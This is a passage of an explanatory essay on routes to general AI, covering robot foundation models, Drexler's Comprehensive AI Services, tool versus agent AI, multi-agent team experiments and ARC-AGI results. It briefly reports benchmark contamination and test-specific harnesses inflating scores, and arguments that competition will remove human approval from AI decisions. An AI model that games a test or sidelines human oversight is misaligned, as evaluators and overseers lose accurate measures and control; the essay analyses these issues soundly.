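That ability seems to come largely from training on web data. O'Neill and colleagues trained two 5-billion-parameter versions of RT-2-X on the same robot data. The version that started from a web-trained model succeeded in 47% of the tests with unfamiliar objects and surroundings and 48.7% of the tests of skills from the other robot. The version that started from scratch succeeded in 1% and 0%.

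This is strong evidence that knowledge from text and images carries over to action, at least in a large network with limited robot data. It probably carries over because, to pick up an unfamiliar fruit, a robot must recognise it and understand the request, and the web has many pictures of fruit with their names. The web has much less information about how hard to squeeze the fruit. Gato's results fit this explanation, since training on text and images helped in the maze, where it received camera images, but not in the two control tasks that involved no images.

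*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent example, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. Its training data showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but the researchers had never collected data of the reverse. When asked to move food back to the fridge, the robot needed help from a second model, an image generator trained on web data. The generator drew what the scene should look like a few seconds later, and the robot moved to match the picture. Without such pictures, robots tend to repeat what they have usually done in a familiar scene.

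General models in 2026 understand a good deal about space without any robot. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), Gemini 4 scored between 72% and 98% on five sets of questions about spatial relations in images. But a robot also has to control its force and recover when an object slips.

### General models against specialists

By 2025 and 2026, general robot models had caught up with specialised ones on many familiar tasks and often did much better when conditions changed. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports an early case, in which Google DeepMind adapted its general model to a new two-armed robot with a small amount of data. The model succeeded on familiar tasks 63% of the time on average, which was about the same as or slightly better than a specialised policy (the program that chooses a robot's movements). It did substantially better than the specialised policy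 when the researchers changed the objects' appearance, shape or starting position.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by the Toyota Research Institute's robot-learning team, found that models first trained on many tasks were more successful and more robust than single-task ones, and learned complex new tasks from a fraction of the data. The team ran blind trials in random order to guard against unintentionally favouring its own robots, which is easy for developers to do.

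*HandsOn* (2026), a simulated test of difficult work with the hands, found a similar advantage for general models. On the 11 tasks that allowed a direct comparison, policies trained for a single task succeeded 9.9% of the time, while seven general models succeeded between 22.7% and 34.5% of the time and an eighth 9.3%. People had completed every task, so even the best models had much room to improve. The general models were also larger or had more prior training, and *HandsOn* cautions that its results cannot separate the effects of these advantages from the benefit of sharing data between tasks. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports that one model, trained once for all its tests, beat most of the specialist models that others had tuned separately for each test.

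The experiments on π0.7 come closer to isolating the effect of breadth. Ai and colleagues trained one version of the model without the most varied fifth of its robot data and another without a random fifth, so both versions had the same amount of data. The version without the most varied fifth did much worse on short tasks for which nobody had collected data, so variety helped beyond the quantity of data.

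Adding more varied data can still make a model worse if the training doesn't distinguish good examples from bad ones. The researchers ranked demonstrations of laundry folding by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. With ordinary training, adding the poorer demonstrations could make the robot perform worse. The researchers therefore labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When they ran the robot, they prompted the model for a fast attempt of quality 5 without mistakes. With these labels, performance kept improving as the data grew, even though the average quality of the demonstrations fell. A sloppy demonstration can still contain a useful grip, and the labels let the model learn from it without copying the sloppiness.

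### Unfamiliar homes, tasks and robots

*π0.5* (2025) tested an earlier Physical Intelligence model more strictly, using only places it had not seen in training, including three real homes. The researchers tested π0.7 in four new kitchens and two new bedrooms, where it followed instructions considerably better than its predecessors.

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, and between 60% and 80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. In the most demanding of these pairings, they asked it to fold shirts with a large industrial pair of arms, although all its laundry data came from other, mostly smaller robots. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced operators who controlled the arms remotely and had also never folded a shirt with them. The model adapted its movements to the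 larger arms by gripping the cloth from straight above, whereas people using the small robot had often tilted the gripper.

The researchers acknowledge that with so much varied data they cannot be sure which tasks are new. Tests by others can be less favourable. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), the older π0.5 succeeded in 24% of attempts at tasks absent from its training, and in 17% of attempts when the objects and movements were also unlike any it had practised. Even among the practised tasks, it took meat off a grill every time but never fitted a piece onto a square peg. These results come from a different model on different tasks, so they do not contradict the π0.7 figures, but they show how much a success rate depends on the choice of tasks.

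According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), general robot policies usually handle new lighting or backgrounds better than a moved camera or different starting positions. This fits the idea that a model can learn from web data to recognise a cup on an unfamiliar table, but needs robot data to learn how to reach the cup from a new angle.

More training data is helping robots handle new combinations of skills. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of recorded movements. The model averaged 57.4% on a broad household test, 10.8 points above the previous best, and gained most on combinations of tasks that were missing from its training. Fine handwork is improving more slowly. In *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, Constantin (2026) notes that one model could now control a humanoid's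 whole body but that its dexterity still lagged. Google DeepMind released a newer version in November, which Parada (2026) presents in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as more dexterous and reliable.

Conventional automation is still better suited to repetitive factory work. A robot that repeats a programmed movement on identical parts needs no general knowledge, and a production line can tolerate very few failures. A general model that succeeds 60% to 80% of the time fails at least one attempt in five. Such a model is more useful for work that varies too much to program in advance, such as tidying a stranger's kitchen.

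### How much practice a new task needs

Developers still train general models further for each commercial job. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service in which customers upload their own data, adapt the company's model to their task and then run it on their robots. Starting with the general model reduces the data and effort they need. Loukides had recommended a similar arrangement for language models in 2022.

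In some experiments, words can replace demonstrations. π0.7 needed more than a bare request to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which its developers had collected no robot data. A person talked it through the steps, such as picking up the potato and opening the fryer. The researchers then used those instructions, without any demonstrations of the movements, to train a second model that gave the directions itself. The robot did about as well with this model as with live coaching.

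According to 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, the rival company Generalist AI reports that its GEN-1.5 model can watch one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds and immediately attempt the task with the objects in new positions, without retraining. Gato had failed to do this. In another trial, a robot that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush used a banana instead when researchers took the brush away. The company compares the short demonstration to reminding the model of something it can almost do already. The basic skills still come from long training. The company's previous model, GEN-1, learned from more than 500,000 hours of data and averaged 99% on several simple tasks, up from 64% for the generation before.

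Specialist models also remain useful for training general ones. π0.7 matched separate models that Physical Intelligence had trained by reinforcement learning to make espresso, build boxes and fold laundry, and it built boxes and folded varied laundry faster than they did. But those specialists had to be trained first, because π0.7 learned partly from recordings of them at work. When Ai and colleagues left out all recordings of robots working on their own, performance fell on all of these tasks. Gato, four years earlier, had also learned its simulated tasks from specialists, but it usually did worse than they did.

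## Comprehensive AI Services: general capability assembled from many tools

The general systems in mathematics, medicine and robotics got their breadth from training one network on varied material. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed another route in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He suggested that a large collection of specialised systems would amount to general intelligence if it could also produce new ones on demand. He called this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. It is a better case for the tool-like path than the comparison with a shovel because it accounts for jobs that no existing tool can do.

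### What a service is

A service does a task for whoever requests it and, in Drexler's words, delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A translation program uses a limited amount of computing time to translate a text, then stops. A driverless car is an agent, because it plans and reacts to traffic, but it is also a service, because its task ends when the passenger gets out. Drexler's definition excludes systems that pursue an open-ended goal.

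A service can have a narrow task and still draw on broad knowledge. Drexler points out that a translation service would translate better with knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, though its only task would still be translation. This makes his proposal easier to defend but blurs the line between a specialised service and a general model with a single job.

In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler distinguished two meanings of intelligence. We call a child intelligent because it can learn, and an expert because she can solve hard problems. People usually have both abilities, but developers can train a program and then release a version that no longer learns. A service can therefore be very competent without being able to learn, as long as the learning happens in the process that produces it.

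That process is AI research and development, which Drexler divides into tasks such as interpreting a customer's request, choosing a network design, testing the product and upgrading it with data from all the copies in use. He thought each task was narrow enough to automate separately. By 2018 he could already point to software that designed neural networks better than human specialists did. As automation spread, people would move from technical work to describing what they wanted and judging the results, and developing new services would eventually become an AI service itself.

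Drexler's CAIS differs from a fixed bundle of programs because it extends itself. The collection might therefore score well even on Chollet's measure of intelligence, although no single program in it has to learn anything.

### A building, from request to delivery

Drexler sketches how such a system could handle engineering design. Suppose a town wants a new public library beside a river. Following his sketch, with details invented for this example, the work might go like this:

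1. **Conversation.** A language service asks the council's staff what they want. With the help of a model that predicts what people approve of, it also raises matters they forgot to mention, such as wheelchair access and flooding.
2. **Specification.** A second service turns the answers into formal requirements, such as floor area, maximum cost and the weight each floor must carry.
3. **Search.** A design service generates thousands of plans. Other services simulate the structure, heating and cost of each one and score it against the requirements. The best plans become the starting point for the next round, and useful partial designs go into a shared collection for later projects.
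4. **Filling a gap.** Several good plans use a new kind of timber panel, and no service can predict how it behaves in a fire. The development services order laboratory tests, train a predictor on most of the results, check it on the rest and add it to the collection.
5. **Choice.** The council compares a few finished designs, perhaps one that costs less and one that is safer in a flood. Separate services look for faults in each. People choose a design, and the authorities approve it.
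6. **Delivery.** Further services prepare the drawings, order materials and schedule the builders. After the library opens, data on its heating and wear help to improve the design services.

No component needs information about both how timber burns and what the council wants. Most steps use existing services, and the system has to acquire a new ability only when it reaches the panels.

### How narrow parts could cover every task

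Something still has to find the right service for each step. Drexler suggests describing every task and every service by a vector, a list of numbers that a network learns to assign so that similar things get similar lists. A program can then compare a task q with a service k by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\cos(q,k) = \frac{q \cdot k}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert k \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the products. The denominator divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the result. Suppose three numbers represent how much a task or tool concerns structures, heat and money. Predicting how a timber frame behaves in a fire might be (2, 3, 0). The task goes to a fire simulator at (1, 3, 0), which has a cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.55 for a beam calculator at (3, 0, 0) and 0 for a cost estimator at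 (0, 0, 1).

Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers. The method also works on a large scale; Drexler notes that the online retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products from among billions.

He pictures the services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks. A task that falls into a gap between tiles goes to a development service, which is slower and uses more resources but covers a much wider area. Together, the services could handle any task, even though most tiles are small.

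Drexler expects many narrow services rather than one broad system because human organisations work that way. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants and engineers, who trained separately because little of what one needs to know helps the others. He also cites a 2017 translation network that contained thousands of small "experts". One part of the network chose a few experts for each fragment of text, and during training the experts came to specialise in different aspects of language without anyone assigning them roles. This is good evidence that dividing labour helps, but weaker evidence for building the parts separately, since the developers trained all the experts together inside one network.

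### Who understands the whole?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) agreed with the forecast that AI services would be able to replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything better than people. For example, a service might learn to imitate lawyers from court documents without understanding the law as they do. But he thought the first strongly superhuman general system would probably be a unified agent.

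One of Ngo's reasons was that many tasks do not divide neatly. While writing about Drexler's theory, he had to keep an overall impression of it in mind, revise that impression as he went, and draw on much else that he knew. He could not see how to split this work between a service that understands ideas and a service that writes essays. People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to build those faculties once in a single system, especially if that system can pick up new tasks without retraining.

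Ngo also doubted that a narrow system could coordinate the services. In the library example, moving the reading room away from the river changes the wheelchair route, the heating and the budget, and some part of the system has to account for all three. An overseer that could do this for any project would need a broad understanding of the world. It would itself be close to general intelligence, with the services as its tools.

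Drexler answers that coordinating work takes different knowledge from doing it. The manager of a chemical plant needs only a limited amount of the chemists' and accountants' knowledge. Ngo guessed that Drexler would also divide the overseer into services. If so, the real disagreement is about whether a divided overseer could compete with a unified one, which experiments can at least partly settle.

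### Tools that become agents

An older debate was about whether AI should act at all. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI". He modeled the idea on Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky thought people should expect AGI to be this kind of tool by default.

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives two reasons to expect the opposite. One is speed. According to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the slowest step limits how much a process can gain from improving the others. If a person takes up a share h of the total time and the machine's part becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

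$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

If a trader's approval takes half the time of each trade, making the software ten times faster makes trading only 1.8 times faster, and even infinitely fast software would at most double the speed. A competitor who removes the trader avoids this limit. The person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

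Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to collect, which examples to study and how long to think about each problem. For example, an experiment that adjusts to its results can often stop after a fraction of the trials a fixed plan would need. An agent can also just answer a question when no action would help, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

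The commercial prediction has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, notes that AI companies are trying to make their systems act more like agents because customers want this. The argument about intelligence has a more mixed record. Language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting text that people had written, without taking actions, though reinforcement learning then made them much better at solving problems.

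All this damages Karnofsky's proposal more than Drexler's, because agents were always among Drexler's services. Drexler expects people to keep making the most important decisions, because speed matters less in long-term strategy than in trading, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer a choice of excellent options. Ngo thought companies would hand even these decisions to AI. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on the advice, there is little reason to have one, and the separate services may merge into a single system that decides and acts. But this merger would come after the services had achieved broad ability, so it would not refute Drexler's account of how that ability arises.

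### What language models changed

Drexler reviewed his proposal after GPT-4 appeared and thought it had mostly held up. People were using AI for bounded tasks such as translating, summarising and writing code, and developers were using language models to produce training data for other language models. He had expected specialised systems to provide these services, but one general technology provided them all. He acknowledged that this significantly weakened his argument that packing broad abilities into one system would be needlessly complex, though he did not think it decisive. He also now argued that general ability makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt a broad model to a narrow role with a little training or just a prompt.

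The concession may be larger than Drexler allowed. At his 2018 talk, someone asked whether a system with both general learning and universal competence would be more competitive. He replied that training one system on everything did not seem coherent. He asked what single reward would teach organic chemistry, ancient Greek and how to control a tennis-playing robot, and why that should be called one task. Predicting text turned out to be a single task that teaches both chemistry and Greek. The tennis example supports Drexler better, because robots still need data about movement.

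### Patchwork AGI

A newer version of the idea starts from agents that are already fairly general. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that together can do what people do although none of them is an AGI. They credit Drexler as a forerunner. Drexler described systems that people develop on purpose, but a patchwork could form unplanned as agents from different companies buy and borrow one another's skills.

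Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B to search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results. They conclude that the group can do financial analysis although no single agent can.

Tomašev and colleagues expect a patchwork AGI mainly for economic reasons. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will often choose a cheaper one that is good enough, and a market will develop for specialised agents and the software that directs work to them. Common standards for connecting agents to tools and to one another would make it easier to join. General ability could then grow gradually, or jump when someone introduced a better coordinator. They would consider the network a patchwork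 AGI if it routinely solved problems that none of its members could solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects.

The financial example doesn't establish that cooperation gives a group new abilities, because agents B, C and D could be three copies of one model, each with a different tool. A single copy with all three tools might then work just as well, and the group's new ability would come from the tools. To find out, researchers have to compare the team with a single agent that has the same tools and the same amount of computation.

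### Teams of agents against single agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made this comparison with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six tests. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. Members of independent teams never communicated. Centralised teams had a coordinator that assigned and checked the work, decentralised teams discussed the work among themselves, and hybrid teams combined a coordinator with discussion. The table shows each change relative to the single agent's score.

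| Test | Single agent | Best kind of team | Change, from worst to best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

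On average, teams changed performance by −0.3%, so the differences between tasks are more informative. Financial analysis can be divided well among agents. A single agent searched for news, then for filings, and didn't examine either in enough depth. In a team, one agent could study the news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the company's operations, before the coordinator combined their findings.

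The opposite happened in the crafting game. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe and put six blocks in place. In a centralised team, one agent researched the recipe and another checked the supplies, which every agent could already see, before a third did the only necessary work. The rest of the effort went into messages. A single agent also keeps the whole history of a task in view, whereas team members lose some of what they know when they compress it into messages. Checking helped to limit errors, which Kim and colleagues estimate were multiplied by 17.2 in independent teams and by 4.4 in centralised ones.

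They also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If this holds generally, teams are most useful for problems near the limit of what a model can do. The agents behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would fit that pattern, since their problem was very hard and offered many approaches to try at once. But the 45% figure is only a rough guide, because two of the six tests used just 20 tasks per combination of model and team, and the statistical result behind the threshold was no longer significant after a stricter correction.

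*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the 45% rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with another model playing the customer. In each team, one agent planned and talked to the customer, a second used the company's database and a third advised on company policy. All three ran the same model and shared a limit on the amount of text they could generate. Of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the researchers' checks, the team did worse than a single agent in 12 and equally well in one. In the main analysis, it trailed by an average of 28 percentage points. In the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team trailed by 13 and 22 points. Without the limit on text, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as much text.

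A design flaw caused part of this failure. The planning agent never saw the technical descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent deviated from about three-quarters of its orders to change a record. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but did not run it on the full set of tests. The flaw is still relevant to Ngo's objection, because the planning agent planned badly when it did not know what the system's other parts could do. The results also depended on which model simulated the customer. With a different model, the team beat the single agent by 10 points in the case that had been a tie.

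Agents with different owners, as in a patchwork, may also fail to coordinate. *Worse Together* (2026) describes tests in which each agent acted for a different user, in settings such as sharing a limited budget or booking through the same system. In all four environments, coordination failures could leave the group worse off than when a single agent coordinated for everyone. A market of agents might develop better rules over time, but these results give little support to the idea that general ability will emerge once enough agents are connected.

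These experiments do not test Drexler's original proposal very directly, because Kim and colleagues and Yang and Shi built their teams from general language models rather than narrow services. Copies of one model have the same knowledge and many of the same blind spots. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of the field, finds that teams are easiest to justify when their members differ, for example in sensors, permissions or expertise. A critic agent adds little if it has read the same misleading material as the agent it is checking.

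There is some evidence that a properly specialised part can help. Yang and Shi cite work by Kang and colleagues in which a program that checks an agent's actions against the conversation raised reliability on the airline tasks by 6 to 12 points. This is a modest version of Drexler's idea, because it adds one tool to a system that was already general.

### One general model with many tools

Many AI products now consist of a general model that calls a search engine, runs code and passes some of its work to other programs. Much of this resembles what Drexler described. The tools do bounded tasks, and the system can do things the model cannot do alone, such as fetching virus sequences reliably.

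But most of the breadth in these products comes from the model. It interprets the request, chooses the tools and makes sense of what they return. If no suitable tool exists, it can often write one. The model therefore does the jobs that Drexler divided among the conversation service, the matching system and the development services, so a general model now fills the role of the overseer that Ngo described.

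Performance also depends on the model. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, more capable models did better on average with the same tools and prompts, whether they worked alone or in teams. Without a model, a person has to work out how to use a search engine and a calculator to handle an unfamiliar request.

A defender of CAIS could reply that a general model answering one request within a fixed budget is itself a service, because its task, resources and time are all bounded. That is true by Drexler's definition, but then almost any product would confirm his theory, and the theory could not help decide between the two paths. It is distinctive only if it predicts that most of the parts are narrow and that breadth comes from combining them, and that prediction has done badly so far.

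Cost could still change this. If specialised models stay much cheaper, companies may send routine requests to them and keep the general model for the rest, much as Tomašev and colleagues expect. Narrow systems would then do most of the work, but the general model would still handle every request that none of them covered.

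## ARC-AGI: learning unfamiliar tasks

A general model can fill the gaps between specialised tools only if it can handle requests nobody prepared it for. ARC-AGI, a series of tests that François Chollet began in 2019, measures how well people and machines work out what to do in tasks they have never seen.

Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, thought most tests of AI measured skill alone. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building a road to somewhere new. A tool can have any amount of skill without being able to learn. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024 to run the ARC-AGI tests, demonstrates this in its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The report describes a program that scores 100% on all the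 public games in the newest version by replaying moves that people recorded earlier, but would be useless in any other game.

### Grid puzzles: versions 1 and 2

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each task is a puzzle made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples, typically three, each with an input grid and the correct output (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The solver then gets a new input and has two attempts to produce its output. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

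In a simple invented puzzle, the first example's input shows the outline of a blue square and a loose blue line on a black background. In the output, the inside of the square is yellow and nothing else has changed. The second example has two blue outlines, one with a gap in its side, and only the unbroken one turns yellow inside. The test grid contains five crooked outlines, three of them closed. Most people would see that they should fill those three with yellow. They need to know what an object is and what "inside" means, but they need no words and no facts from school.

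Chollet and colleagues restrict the puzzles to this kind of knowledge, which children normally have before age four. Every puzzle follows a different rule, so solving one does not reveal the answer to the next.

Two people who tried the private puzzles of version 1 scored 97% and 98%. Programs did much worse for years. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, reached about 20% by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. Making language models bigger hardly helped, since even GPT-4.5 scored around 10%. Scores rose when systems began to adapt to each puzzle while they worked on it. In 2024 the best contest entry reached 53.5% by briefly retraining a network on each new puzzle's examples. At the end of that year, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 roughly matched people.

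Version 2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that take people about five minutes on average instead of thirty seconds. At first o3 scored no more than 2% on it. The best contest entry of 2025 reached 24%, and by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%.

Some of the most surprising results came from tiny networks built only for these puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of a typical language model. It drafts an answer, then revises the draft and its internal state up to 16 times. It scored 45% on version 1 and 8% on version 2. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and is not trained before it is given a puzzle. It then trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. It solved 20% of version 1. Neither network can hold a conversation or write a program. These results show that a system can learn from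 very few examples without being able to do many kinds of task, so a good score on the puzzles is weak evidence that a system is general.

High scores by large models had a different weakness, because the models may have trained on similar puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to green and magenta, although its input contained only numbers and nobody had told it which colours they stood for. Its training data evidently included ARC puzzles. A developer can also have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successes. After millions of rounds, a supposedly new puzzle may closely resemble one the model has practised. Chollet and colleagues thought something like this had happened, by accident or on purpose, but could not measure how much it had raised the scores.

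### Unknown games: version 3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games that a studio made for the test. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The instructions for AI models begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and otherwise cover only how to submit a move.

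In the public game cd82, for example, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover both effects and then realise that the aim is to reproduce a pattern in the top left corner. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned with new complications. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make every game different, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

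The score depends on how many actions a system needs as well as on how many levels it completes. *ARC-AGI-3* treats each action as a unit of experience, so a system that understands a game after 20 moves has learned it more efficiently than one that needs 200. For a completed level, *VISTA* (2026) gives the official scorer's rule as

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the human baseline. If the baseline is 30 actions and the system takes 50, it scores (30/50)² = 0.36, or 36%. With 25 actions the square would be 1.44, and the cap reduces this to 1.15. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the third has a weight of 3/15, so a score of 36% on it adds 7.2 percentage points to the result for the game. The final score is the average over all games. Thinking is free,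 because only moves that affect the game count as actions.

### The human baseline

ARC Prize paid almost 500 members of the public to play the games at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people played each game, and each person had one attempt and no instructions. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. Individual players often failed. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, while only two of fourteen finished another. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would score 48%.

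A system that scores 100% is therefore well above the average person. The baseline also leaves out everyone who got stuck, so on a hard level it compares the machine with the better players. Before April 2026, the baseline was even stricter because the second-best player set it. ARC Prize changed the rule because, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could ruin a player's score however well they reasoned afterwards.

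### Why models failed in the spring

The best models scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out. Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, did no better that spring, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of the two models' games and the reasoning behind their moves.

Most often, the models noticed what a key did but failed to work out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus had seen the container turn by its fourth action and the paint by its sixth, but it never connected them with the pattern it had to copy. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted its moves playing it that way.

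Completing a level could also reinforce a model's misunderstanding of the game. In another game, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions while misinterpreting a click as teleporting its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

These failures are roughly what one would expect from a model with many borrowed skills that did not fit the task. They supported Chollet's view that language models could reason only about subjects they had knowledge of, whereas people can reason about things they know nothing about. Within a few months, however, an OpenAI experiment suggested that the failures were partly caused by something outside the model.

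### OpenAI's July experiment

A model plays the games through a harness, and *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that the test does not prescribe how the harness manages memory, tools or planning. ARC Prize chose a very plain harness so that it could compare all companies' models under the same conditions.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* identified two ways this plain harness caused the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model to lose information. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model still had access to its earlier moves and brief notes on them, but it had to interpret the game again every time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

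OpenAI ran the same model on the public games with two changes. The model kept its reasoning from one move to the next, and it summarised a long history instead of losing the beginning (compaction). Its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and it tested the model only on the public games. Still, the model's training had not changed, so the test had been measuring the effect of forced forgetting as well as the ability to learn. The forgetting may also explain part of GPT-5.5's poor performance in the spring.

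ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of better harnesses. Before the launch, it had hired researchers to build harnesses for three known games and then tested them on other games. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that such a harness contains a strategy that suits certain games, and that a high score partly measures the intelligence of the harness's designers.

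In his reply to OpenAI, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejected harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of it, but accepted general settings that any customer can use. Companies would then use different settings, which makes comparison harder, but Chollet considered this acceptable if everyone reported the settings and the cost.

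### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it in both ways on 55 games that it keeps out of public view. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning and used compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, including these four (costs rounded to the nearest $100):

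| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra did far better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

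Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the private games. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still eight times Sol's score.

It is an open question whether the memory should count as part of Astra's intelligence. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. The Next Web objects that the 99.9% score came from an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. It acknowledges, however, that the adapter uses features available to any developer.

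The case for counting the memory is stronger when a harness adds nothing else. The adapter contained no rules or strategies for particular games, and it preserved Astra's own reasoning. A chess player who forgot every thought after each move and had only a few notes would play far below her real strength, and the people who set the human baseline kept their memories. The Standard harness measures the narrower but useful ability to recognise during a game what will matter later and write it down.

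No specialised program supplied the solutions in either run, so the argument about memory does not show that Astra is a collection of tools. It also does not settle whether a model can keep what it learns from one job to the next, because the model starts afresh in each game.

Other results suggest that some earlier models had more ability than their official scores showed. The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, report that Anthropic's Opus 5 completed every level and scored 99.95% with their general harness, compared with its official score of 30.16%. The comparison is loose because the official score came from the private games, and outsiders can normally use only the public ones.

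### Actions and cost

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. Brute-force programs do still need many more actions than people, but the foundation found that the best models either get stuck or, once they understand the rules, are about as efficient as a person.

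Astra was much less cost-efficient than the human testers. Its best run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Those fees overstate the cost of human thinking, since they mostly pay for people's time. The foundation estimates that the electricity to power a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

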